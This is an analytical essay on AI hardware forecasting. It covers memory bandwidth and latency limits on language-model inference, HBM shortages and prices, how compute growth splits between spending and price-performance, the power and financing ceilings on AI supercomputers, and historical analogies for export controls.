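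Some programs did hit the memory wall. Ten years after the forecast, McKee (2004) reviewed the controversy in *Reflections on the memory wall* and asked which types of application were affected, a better question than whether computers in general had hit the wall. Kruger (2008), in slides for the Hot Chips conference, reported that processors sat idle 65–75% of the time in transaction processing and up to 95% in scientific computing. A processor idle 75% of the time does a quarter of the work it could. For people running those programs, the forecast was roughly right, to within a few years.

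### Latency and bandwidth

Wulf and McKee's equation is about latency, the delay between asking for data and receiving it. Bandwidth is the volume of data that arrives per second. A manufacturer can double bandwidth by adding a second set of wires, but the first byte won't arrive any sooner.

Bandwidth has improved much faster than latency. In *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, Patterson (2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth improved 120- to 2,200-fold, while latency improved 4- to 20-fold.

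Extra bandwidth can hide latency through prefetching, in which the computer guesses which data a program will need and requests it early. Wulf and McKee had ruled out prefetching because they assumed that programs were already using all the available bandwidth. As bandwidth grew, computers had enough to fetch data early, even if some of it was never used.

AI accelerators depend heavily on the same trick. To use a memory's full bandwidth, the amount of data in transit at any moment must equal bandwidth multiplied by latency. One stack of HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, can deliver about 1,638 gigabytes a second in 32-byte reads, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). If each read takes 100 nanoseconds, the chip needs about 5,000 reads in progress at once to keep that stack busy. An accelerator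 with thousands of cores can manage this, so it tolerates high latency much better than a shortage of bandwidth.

Latency still matters when a user wants answers very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency has not improved. The delays add up when the target is less than a millisecond per word.

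### The roofline test

Most of the methods that helped ordinary computers cope with slow memory don't help much when a language model generates text. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every weight the model uses. A cache helps little because the weights don't fit in it, and the chip reads all of them before it needs any one again. Prefetching works well because the order of the weights is known in advance, but it can't reduce how many bytes the chip has to move.

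The roofline test shows whether a given job will run into this limit. Its first ingredient is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves. The chip's speed on the job is then

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, speed rises in a straight line with arithmetic intensity and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof. The corner is where arithmetic intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Each second, an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes, so its corner is at about 295 operations per byte. A job below that is memory-bound and leaves some of the chip's computing power unused.

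A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. To generate a token for one user, the chip performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which is one operation per byte. The H100 therefore runs at 1/295 of its peak speed, about 0.3%.

Reading a user's question puts much less load on memory than writing the answer, because the chip can process all the words of the question together and use each weight many times. According to Ma and Patterson, computing speed often limits this first phase, called prefill, while memory limits the second, called decode.

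*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models on an Intel processor. BERT, an older model, handles all the words of a text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time. GPT-2 is nearly the same size as the smaller version of BERT and needed about the same number of operations, but it took much longer because it moved far more data. An analyst who compared only the number of operations would have expected the two to take equally long.

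### Serving many users at once

Companies get around the problem by batching, or generating the next token for many users together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so operations per byte rise with the number of users. *Token economics* (2026), notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, reduces the calculation to the time needed for computing and the time needed for moving data. Each step takes at least as long as the longer of the two.

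The table applies this to a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights on one H100. Reading the 60 gigabytes of weights takes 17.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users.

| Users in the batch | Time to calculate, milliseconds | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 56 | 56 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 56 | 1,790 |
| 295 | 17.9 | 56 | 16,500 |
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 16 | 16,500 |

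Up to 295 users, each extra user costs almost nothing. Beyond that, the total stops growing and everyone's text slows down.

The table is too optimistic because it leaves out the KV cache, the record that the chip keeps of each conversation. Users share the weights but not these records, and the chip has to read every record at each step. If each record takes up 1 gigabyte, arithmetic intensity can never rise above 60 operations per byte, however large the batch, because every additional user adds another gigabyte to read. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 60, which leaves room for 20 users. A batch of that size gives 15 operations per byte and uses about 5% of the chip's computing power. In this example, memory capacity is therefore the first limit, ahead of bandwidth.

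Recent changes in AI models have made this harder. Long conversations need larger records, and reasoning models write thousands of extra tokens before they answer. Many models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's parts, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. If each token goes to 8 of them, an expert sees only 1/32 of the batch on average, so keeping an H100 busy takes about 9,400 users instead of 295. AI agents can also work for hundreds of steps on one task. SemiAnalysis finds that these long sessions fill up HBM, so operators have to move some of the records to slower memory and bring them back when needed.

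Some designers tried to do without HBM. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Groq's chip keeps its data in a few hundred megabytes of on-chip memory that delivers roughly 80 terabytes a second, over 20 times the bandwidth of an H100. But if each chip holds 250 megabytes, the 60-gigabyte model above needs 240 chips. Cerebras took the same approach with a chip the size of a wafer. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

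### Whether the gap is still growing

Gholami and colleagues found that, over two decades, the peak speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. In total, peak speed rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and bandwidth between chips 30-fold. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte moved to or from memory rises 23-fold in a decade.

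Ma and Patterson's figures for Nvidia's GPUs imply a much slower change. Between 2012 and 2022, computing speed on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth rose 4.7-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from shorter number formats. Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain in computing speed, which a comparison using only 64-bit numbers leaves out.

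On the newest chips, whether computing speed is still outgrowing memory bandwidth depends on the number format. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, while 16-bit speed grew 4-fold and 8-bit speed almost ninefold, so the gap narrowed for 16-bit numbers and widened for 8-bit ones. The H100 needs a batch of 295 users to stay busy with either 16-bit or 8-bit weights, whereas Rubin needs about 210 with 16-bit weights and about 460 with 8-bit weights. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that the gap would continue to grow, which is right for the formats that chip designers now favour but not for 16-bit numbers.

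Nvidia raised bandwidth partly by adding more stacks of memory to each GPU. The V100 of 2017 had four stacks and Rubin has eight, according to Ma and Patterson's table of HBM generations. The bandwidth of a single stack rose from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 for HBM4 in 2026, or 24% a year. Adding stacks can make a GPU's total bandwidth grow faster than that for a while, but each stack takes up space beside the processor, and HBM is scarce.

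Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total had grown 4.1-fold a year. It multiplied estimated shipments of each chip by the chip's published bandwidth. The hardest part was separating sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have different memory but are reported together, so the researchers had to model how quickly the H200 replaced the H100. They put the total between 68 and 75 million terabytes a second and the growth between 4.0- and 4.5-fold a year.

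The 4.1 figure for bandwidth isn't directly comparable with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, so it doesn't show that memory is growing faster. It measures growth in a running total that starts in 2022, and such totals grow quickly at first. If shipments start at 1 and grow 2.5-fold a year, the total rises from 1 to 3.5 in the second year, even though the growth rate of shipments hasn't changed. The bandwidth figure also includes the surge of 2023.

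Comparing the two totals at about the same date is safer. The total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second is equivalent to that of about 21 million H100s, while the total computing power of the world's AI chips was equivalent to that of just over 15 million. The typical AI chip in use therefore has somewhat more bandwidth for its computing power than an H100, and a forecast in H100-equivalents will differ depending on whether it counts bandwidth or computing power.

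The capacity to run AI models also appears to be growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses a new index that rates chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. If both rates lasted four years, a forecast based on computing power alone would underestimate this capacity about tenfold. But the estimate covers only one year, and the gain may reflect a single change of chip generation.

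### Memory and packaging as limits on production

Memory also limits how many accelerators the industry can make. Each accelerator needs a processor, HBM stacks and packaging, so a shortage of any one holds up production. Suppose in one quarter there are enough processors for 3 million accelerators and enough packaging capacity for 2.5 million, but only 16 million HBM stacks. At eight stacks each, manufacturers can finish only 2 million accelerators, and another processor factory would not raise that number.

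In 2025 the shortage moved from packaging to HBM, and Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the year's HBM production. Even if AI companies had bought all of it, they could have made at most 11% more chips. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but this takes time and leaves less memory for phones and computers.

HBM was becoming more expensive before the shortage. Ma and Patterson show that its price per gigabyte, and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM's price per gigabyte, by contrast, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. But DRAM is also improving more slowly than it did, since quadrupling the capacity of a single chip used to take three to six years and the latest quadrupling is taking more than ten.

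The shortage then pushed prices up much further. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper report that a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack will rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. That would raise the memory cost of a Rubin with eight stacks from $4,800 to $10,400. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, expects a similar increase and attributes it to demand for Rubin, higher production costs for HBM4, and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity. Memory was already the largest component cost of an AI chip. DigitalToday reports Epoch AI's estimate that it made up 63% of the total at the end of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73%.

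SK Hynix says the memory shortage could continue through 2030, Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. In October 2026, the company had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. A month later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that SK Hynix had sold out through 2029, that Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, and that Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027. The two accounts of SK Hynix are hard to reconcile unless the company signed many contracts in a few weeks or "sold out" includes looser commitments.

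A seller has good reason to predict a long shortage, because worried customers sign contracts. SK Hynix is raising its investment by about a third, to at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, which will eventually add supply. Its operating profit in the third quarter was 80% of revenue, so prices could fall a long way if demand weakened. Its shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, which suggests investors consider that possible. The contracts are good evidence of a shortage through 2027, but there is little evidence for 2030 beyond the company's own forecast.

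### Counting the work that chips can do

Wulf and McKee knew of several ways to get around the memory wall but dismissed them as one-time gains. A forecaster can estimate how long each one delays the wall. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes a chip has to read by three quarters. That offsets about four years of growth in the gap between computing speed and bandwidth at the rate Gholami and colleagues found, or nine years at the slower rate in Ma and Patterson's figures.

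To increase capacity, Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, suggest stacking flash memory, the kind used for storage in phones, in the same way as HBM. One stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for HBM4, at about the same bandwidth. Flash is slow to respond and wears out when a chip writes to it often, so it would suit a model's weights, which don't change in use, but not the records of conversations. Stacked flash is still a proposal for research, so a forecast for the next two or three years should not depend on it.

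When FLOP/s is no longer the limit, bandwidth can also be a misleading guide to performance. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two of Nvidia's rack-sized systems on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights. On paper, the newer system could do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. At its best it did 2.31 times as much, more than either FLOP/s or bandwidth would have predicted, because its larger memory made room for a more efficient way of dividing up the model.

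A better measure is finished work, such as the number of tokens or agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Artificial Analysis replays recordings of real coding agents and measures how many a system can support per megawatt of electricity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many requests to one model, Kimi K2.6, the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could handle. But models and software change every few months, so successive results soon stop being comparable. Forecasters projecting several years ahead still need separate figures for computing speed, bandwidth and memory capacity. FLOP/s remains the natural starting point for training, which processes many tokens together, although slow connections between chips can also hold training back.

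For the number of chips, the forecaster should project every scarce component and take the lowest result in each year. In the production example, HBM allows 2 million accelerators a quarter and packaging 2.5 million. Suppose HBM supply grows 60% a year and packaging 40%. Packaging becomes the limit again after

ln(2.5 / 2) / ln(1.6 / 1.4) ≈ 1.7 years

After five years, there would be enough HBM for 21 million accelerators a quarter but enough packaging for only 13.4 million. A forecaster who correctly identified memory as today's bottleneck but projected only memory supply would overestimate accelerator production by more than 50%.

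## Separating spending growth from cheaper computing

Component supplies limit how many accelerators manufacturers can make, but customers also have to pay for them. The computing power they buy grows when they spend more and when each dollar buys more. Price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, has risen for most of the history of computing, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long. A forecaster who extends the combined growth rate of computing power assumes that budgets will keep growing as fast as before.

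### Splitting a growth rate

Computing power equals money spent multiplied by price-performance, so their yearly growth factors multiply too:

g = s × p

Computing power grows by a factor g = s × p, where s is the growth factor for spending and p is the growth factor for price-performance. Because the factors multiply, growth of 90% in one and 32% in the other combines to about 150%, rather than 122%. The logarithms of the factors add, so spending's share of the growth is ln(s) / ln(g).

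*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had AI chips and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest machine at the time. The researchers fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, but it includes about half of the machines behind the 25 largest training runs. Where an owner had not published a machine's cost, the researchers estimated it from the number of chips and their prices. They expect nine in ten of their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

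The speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of their hardware grew 1.9-fold a year. Spending therefore accounted for ln(1.9) / ln(2.5), or about 70%, of the growth in speed. The table applies the same calculation to two of Epoch AI's 2026 estimates.

| What grew | Computing power, per year | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
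| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.32-fold (implied) | 70% |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.68-fold (implied) | 1.49-fold | 56% |
| Training of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.43-fold (implied) | 78% |

The shares of growth attributed to spending are approximate. For supercomputers, the 90% ranges that Pilz and colleagues give for speed and cost allow a share anywhere from 59% to 85%. Comparing only the first and last record holders gives 88%. Colossus, which xAI built for an estimated $7 billion, was 57 times as fast in 2025 as the US government's Summit was in 2019, and cost 35 times as much. But Summit's owners may have received a discount, which would make later machines look like worse value.

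Pilz and colleagues also split the growth into 1.6 times as many chips each year and chips 1.6 times as fast. The faster chips cost more, so these equal factors don't mean that money and technology contributed equally. The cost of a machine per chip rose about 1.19-fold a year (1.9 / 1.6), and that increase is spending too.

The cost of a training run depends partly on how long the company uses its chips. The duration of the longest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, which raises spending without requiring a bigger machine. This source of growth is likely to end soon, because at that rate the largest runs in 2030 would last about 16 months, longer than Pilz and colleagues consider optimal.

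The spending rate implied by chip sales has some independent support. Without the inflation adjustment, price-performance rose 45% a year, which implies that spending grew 72% a year. Epoch AI separately estimated from company accounts, as The Decoder reports, that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year. The close match is partly luck, since capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary servers.

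### Why price-performance rises in jumps

Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The 49% growth rate has a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The quarterly figures also show how much the split changed over three years:

| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Computing power | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
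| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1-fold | almost unchanged | 4.0-fold | about 100% |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 43% |

A chip's speed is fixed when it goes on sale, and its price usually changes slowly. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought only about 25% more computing speed by the end of that period. Average speed per dollar rises quickly when buyers switch to a new generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later, and the later Blackwell version, the GB300, gives 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100.

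A forecaster who uses only the 2025 figures would therefore greatly overestimate how fast price-performance will grow. The 49% rate looks more durable. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance over nine years, which is also 49% a year.

Average price-performance can change with the mix of products sold, even without technical progress. Nvidia's H20 for China gives less than a third of the H100's speed per dollar, and it accounted for 10% of spending at the end of 2024. A year later, Epoch AI recorded no spending on it. Without the H20, price-performance would have grown 1.66-fold during 2025 instead of 1.8-fold, so some of the apparent improvement came from a change in trade policy.

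Suppliers' profit margins cause a larger distortion. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but values Google's own chips, called TPUs, at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. A dollar spent on a TPU v6e appears to buy 2.5 times as much speed as one spent on a GB300, partly because Nvidia's price includes a high margin. If all spending went to GB300s and half of it then moved to TPUs, measured price-performance would rise 76% even if neither company had improved its chips.

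Spending growth and cheaper computing also aren't independent, because Nvidia can adjust its margins. It can keep prices high while customers compete for its chips, and it could cut them if spending fell. A price cut would replace some of the lost growth in compute, but only once, because the price can't stay below the cost of production. Rising HBM prices have the opposite effect because they make the chips more expensive to produce.

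Published peak speeds are another weak point, since real programs rarely reach them. Measured progress also depends on the number format. Lohn and Musser (2022) found in *AI and Compute* that Nvidia's A100 of 2020 gave only 5% more 32-bit speed per dollar than the V100 of 2017, although Nvidia's chips had become two to three times as fast at training by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI partly corrects for this by using TPP, the rating in the American export rules, which does not rise when a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

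### How earlier computers grew

Estimates of long-run growth in price-performance differ a good deal. Lohn and Musser cite research finding that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.3 years from the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a tenfold gain every four years for the previous quarter-century and every 12 years for the most recent period.

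| Source | Period | Growth per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | 1940s to about 2020 | 35% | 3.3-fold |
| Lohn and Musser | about 2011 to 2021 | 15–26% | 1.7- to 2.5-fold |
| Carey | about 1992 to 2017 | 78% | 10-fold |
| Carey | 2011 to 2017 | 21% | 2.2-fold |
| Pilz and colleagues (implied) | 2019 to 2025 | 32% | 3.0-fold |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 4.9-fold |

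The sources measured different hardware in different number formats, so the table can't show whether progress has really sped up since 2017. But all of these rates are far below the 150% a year at which AI computing power has been growing.

For decades, the computing power used to train AI models grew about as fast as hardware became cheaper. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that it doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010, or 41% growth a year. If computing power per dollar rose 35% a year, cheaper hardware explains 87% of that growth. Since 2010, training compute has doubled about every six months, and most of the acceleration has come from higher spending.

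Government supercomputers are an example of how computing grows when budgets rise more slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the speed of the top machine in the TOP500 ranking, measured on 64-bit numbers, grew 45% a year between 1994 and 2023. Growth seems to have slowed towards the end of that period. China's TaihuLight led with 93 petaflops in 2016 and Japan's Fugaku with 442 in 2021, an increase of 37% a year, though two machines are thin evidence for a trend. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost.

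### Forecasts that growth would become unaffordable

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed part of the growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years because the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

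Carey calculated how long anyone could afford it. If the largest training run costs S0 today, its cost grows by a factor s each year and the most anyone would pay is B, the trend has to end within

t = ln(B / S0) / ln(s)

years. Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, and expected the cost of the largest run to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Private companies would reach a limit of $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, in five to six years. Hardware that was suddenly 1,000 times cheaper would add only three or four years.

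Lohn and Musser based their projection on Google's cloud prices. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, one training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They also estimated that by December 2025 a single run would need every accelerator in every data center for three years, or by December 2026 if they had underestimated the supply tenfold.

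When training costs grow this fast, a rough budget limit is enough to estimate when they will reach it. Lohn and Musser put the yearly cost of the Apollo program at 2.2% of GDP. Carey's figures for NASA's peak year, $4.5 billion in an $815 billion economy, give about 0.6%. Correcting that fourfold difference would change the date at which a training run costs as much as Apollo by only about seven months.

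Both forecasts were right that the trend would break, and it broke long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, compared with the 20,000 projected by the trend. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Carey's calculation implies a run of about 13 million petaflop/s-days by early 2022. The largest run known to Epoch AI by early 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5.8 million. Companies may have kept larger runs secret, but probably none large enough to return to the old trend.

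Lohn and Musser's forecast was less accurate. They expected progress to come much more from better algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in computing, and advised governments not to rely on outspending rivals. But Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much computing as GPT-3, released five years earlier. Growth in computing had slowed from 11.5-fold a year but was still between four- and fivefold.

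The formula shows why the slower trend could last longer. Costs take 3.3 years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion if they grow tenfold a year, 6.1 years at 3.5-fold and 11.8 years at 1.9-fold. An analyst who proves that one growth rate is unaffordable still has to work out which lower rate will replace it. In 2022 Epoch AI measured a doubling time of about six months and asked when growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law, which had still not happened by late 2026.

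### Four years with and without more money

Four more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by 39. Cheaper computing would contribute a factor of about 4.9, and higher spending would contribute a factor of 7.9.

Investors seem to expect much less growth in spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2030, which means almost no growth after 2027. The table includes one case in which spending on AI chips follows this forecast and another in which it follows the five cloud companies' operating cash flow, which has been growing about 23% a year.

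| Spending on AI chips | Yearly growth in computing power | Computing power sold after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 68% a year, as it has since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 39 times today's |
| Grows 23% a year, like cash flow | 1.83-fold | 11 times |
| Follows the consensus forecast | 1.66-fold | 7.6 times |
| Stays flat | 1.49-fold | 4.9 times |
| Falls by half over the four years | 1.25-fold | 2.5 times |

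If price-performance grows between 36% and 66% a year, the flat-spending result would be between 3.4 and 7.6 times today's level, and the usual forecast errors widen that range further. Uncertainty about spending still matters more than uncertainty about price-performance. These figures describe new sales. The total number of chips in use would keep growing for a while even if sales fell, because most chips last several years.

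The consensus forecast is weak evidence of a limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose 50%, from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Analysts who were that far off about the current year may have no good way to forecast 2030.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

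### Ceilings on money

If cloud companies' capital spending grew 7.9-fold in four years, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The same growth would raise that share to 11%, or somewhat less if the economy grows. This is possible, but it would probably require AI revenue to reach a scale that no technology has reached so quickly.

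A nearer limit is how much the companies can pay from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If spending kept growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, they would need outside financing for 28% of their spending one year after that point and 73% after four years. They could borrow, sell shares or lease equipment.

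FactSet (2026) finds that all five companies are relying more on outside finance. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose 30%.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This shows that investors will finance very fast growth at a company that is doing well. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because a fall in AI revenue or share prices could make lenders more cautious about every company at once.

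### Ceilings on power and chips

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the largest AI supercomputer would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. It would be about as fast as 20 million H100s. They considered power the most likely obstacle, since 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site used close to that much.

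So far, the largest sites have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Their trends gave a machine equal to 500,000 H100s for June 2026, with 0.6 gigawatts of power and $14 billion of hardware. By that spring, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $35 billion. Subtracting $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings, as Pilz and colleagues do, leaves $24 billion for hardware, 1.7 times their projection. However, the projection is for a single machine, and a company may not use a whole site as one.

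Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year from August 2024, though errors in the data could put the rate between 2.3- and 5.1-fold. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, slightly ahead of the trend Pilz and colleagues extended. The record would have to double every year from then to reach 20 million by June 2030.

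The record for power at a single site would have to double about every 17 months to go from 1.1 GW in spring 2026 to 9 GW in June 2030. That is slower than its recent growth, as it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies need about two years to build a 1 GW site, so work on a 9 GW site would have to start by mid-2028 at the latest. Permits, electrical equipment and local opposition could all delay it.

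Paying for such a machine looks like less of a problem. Including buildings, it would cost $290 billion, or $32 billion a gigawatt, almost exactly the cost per gigawatt of New Carlisle. The Information reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the cost higher, at up to $50 billion a gigawatt, which would bring the total to $450 billion. Spread over two years, these two totals would be 12% to 19% of the capital spending analysts expect from the large cloud companies.

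A company that can't get 9 GW in one place can divide a training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Total computing power is therefore limited by total electricity supply, not by the size of the largest site. The performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year, or 3.2-fold in four years. At that rate, if the computing power sold each year grew 39-fold over four years, each year's new chips would need 12 times as much power by the end.

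At $32–50 billion a gigawatt, the $777 billion of capital spending in 2026 would buy roughly 16 to 24 GW of new capacity. Twelve times as much would be about 190 to 290 GW added in one year. According to The Information, McKinsey projects that data centers worldwide will need 156 GW in total by 2030. The calculation is crude because some of the spending is not on AI, but continued 2.5-fold growth would still need far more electricity than McKinsey expects. If the power available for new chips each year stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as efficiency.

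Chip supply is unlikely to prevent the construction of one very large machine. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take under eight months to ship 2 million. Pilz and colleagues estimate that 2 million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030. The range is wide mainly because the forecast they cite is for production to grow by 30% to 100% a year until then. Their starting production figures also differed by more than a factor of two.

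Training runs can't outgrow chip production indefinitely. Frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's new computing power roughly doubles each year. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts the chips sold through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they could do about 120 times as much computing as Grok 4's training needed. If the largest run's share kept doubling, it would need all of the world's AI chips after about seven years. Companies also need most of their chips to serve customers, so growth in training would have to slow well before then.

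If chips become 1.6 times as fast each year, the industry needs about 56% more chips a year to increase computing power 2.5-fold annually. If chip production grew only 30% a year, the low end of the forecast, the computing power sold would still be about 19 times as large after four years. That is more than the companies could buy if their spending grew only as fast as their cash flow. On these figures, the companies would run short of money before they ran short of chips, unless HBM production falls behind.

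## Testing whether past cases resemble AI compute today

A past case is a useful guide to AI computing in 2026 only if the feature that produced its result is still present, so an analyst tests the analogy by identifying that feature and checking for it. A general resemblance is not enough. China today and the Soviet Union in the Cold War are both rival superpowers facing American-led controls, but that similarity doesn't explain why Soviet computers were so far behind.

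| Past case | What happened | Feature that produced the result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet purchase of a memory factory, 1976 | Output stayed below 5% of capacity for 18 months | An economy that absorbed technology badly |
| French presses for the Soviet Union, 1976 | The Soviet Union got its presses | A partner government that put sales first |
| Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019 | Buyers soon found other sources | Suppliers outside the control |
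| Toshiba–Kongsberg sales, 1981–83 | Eight machines were enough to make quieter propellers | A small order of machines that stay useful for years |
| American limits on computer speed from 1996 | Ordinary products overtook the limits | Mass sales to commercial buyers |

### How well the target absorbs technology

The Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology but struggled to use it. Lind and Mastanduno describe Soviet managers who made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to turn the valve three times with both hands.

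China is far better than the Soviet Union was at acquiring and using foreign technology. It supplies 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 80% of solar-cell exports, and it built its solar industry partly with Australian research and Californian venture capital. When Washington cut Huawei off from 7-nanometre chips, the company built its 5G base stations with 28-nanometre ones. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that China is getting banned technology and using it well, so controls should hold it back less than they did the Soviet Union.

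But solar cells and batteries had no equivalent of ASML, and China has missed its industrial targets mainly where a few foreign companies held the specialized knowledge. Camba adds that Chinese companies learned from American firms producing in China how to make telephone equipment and electric cars. On this view, chip controls exist to prevent the same kind of learning, so China's past success is a reason to have them.

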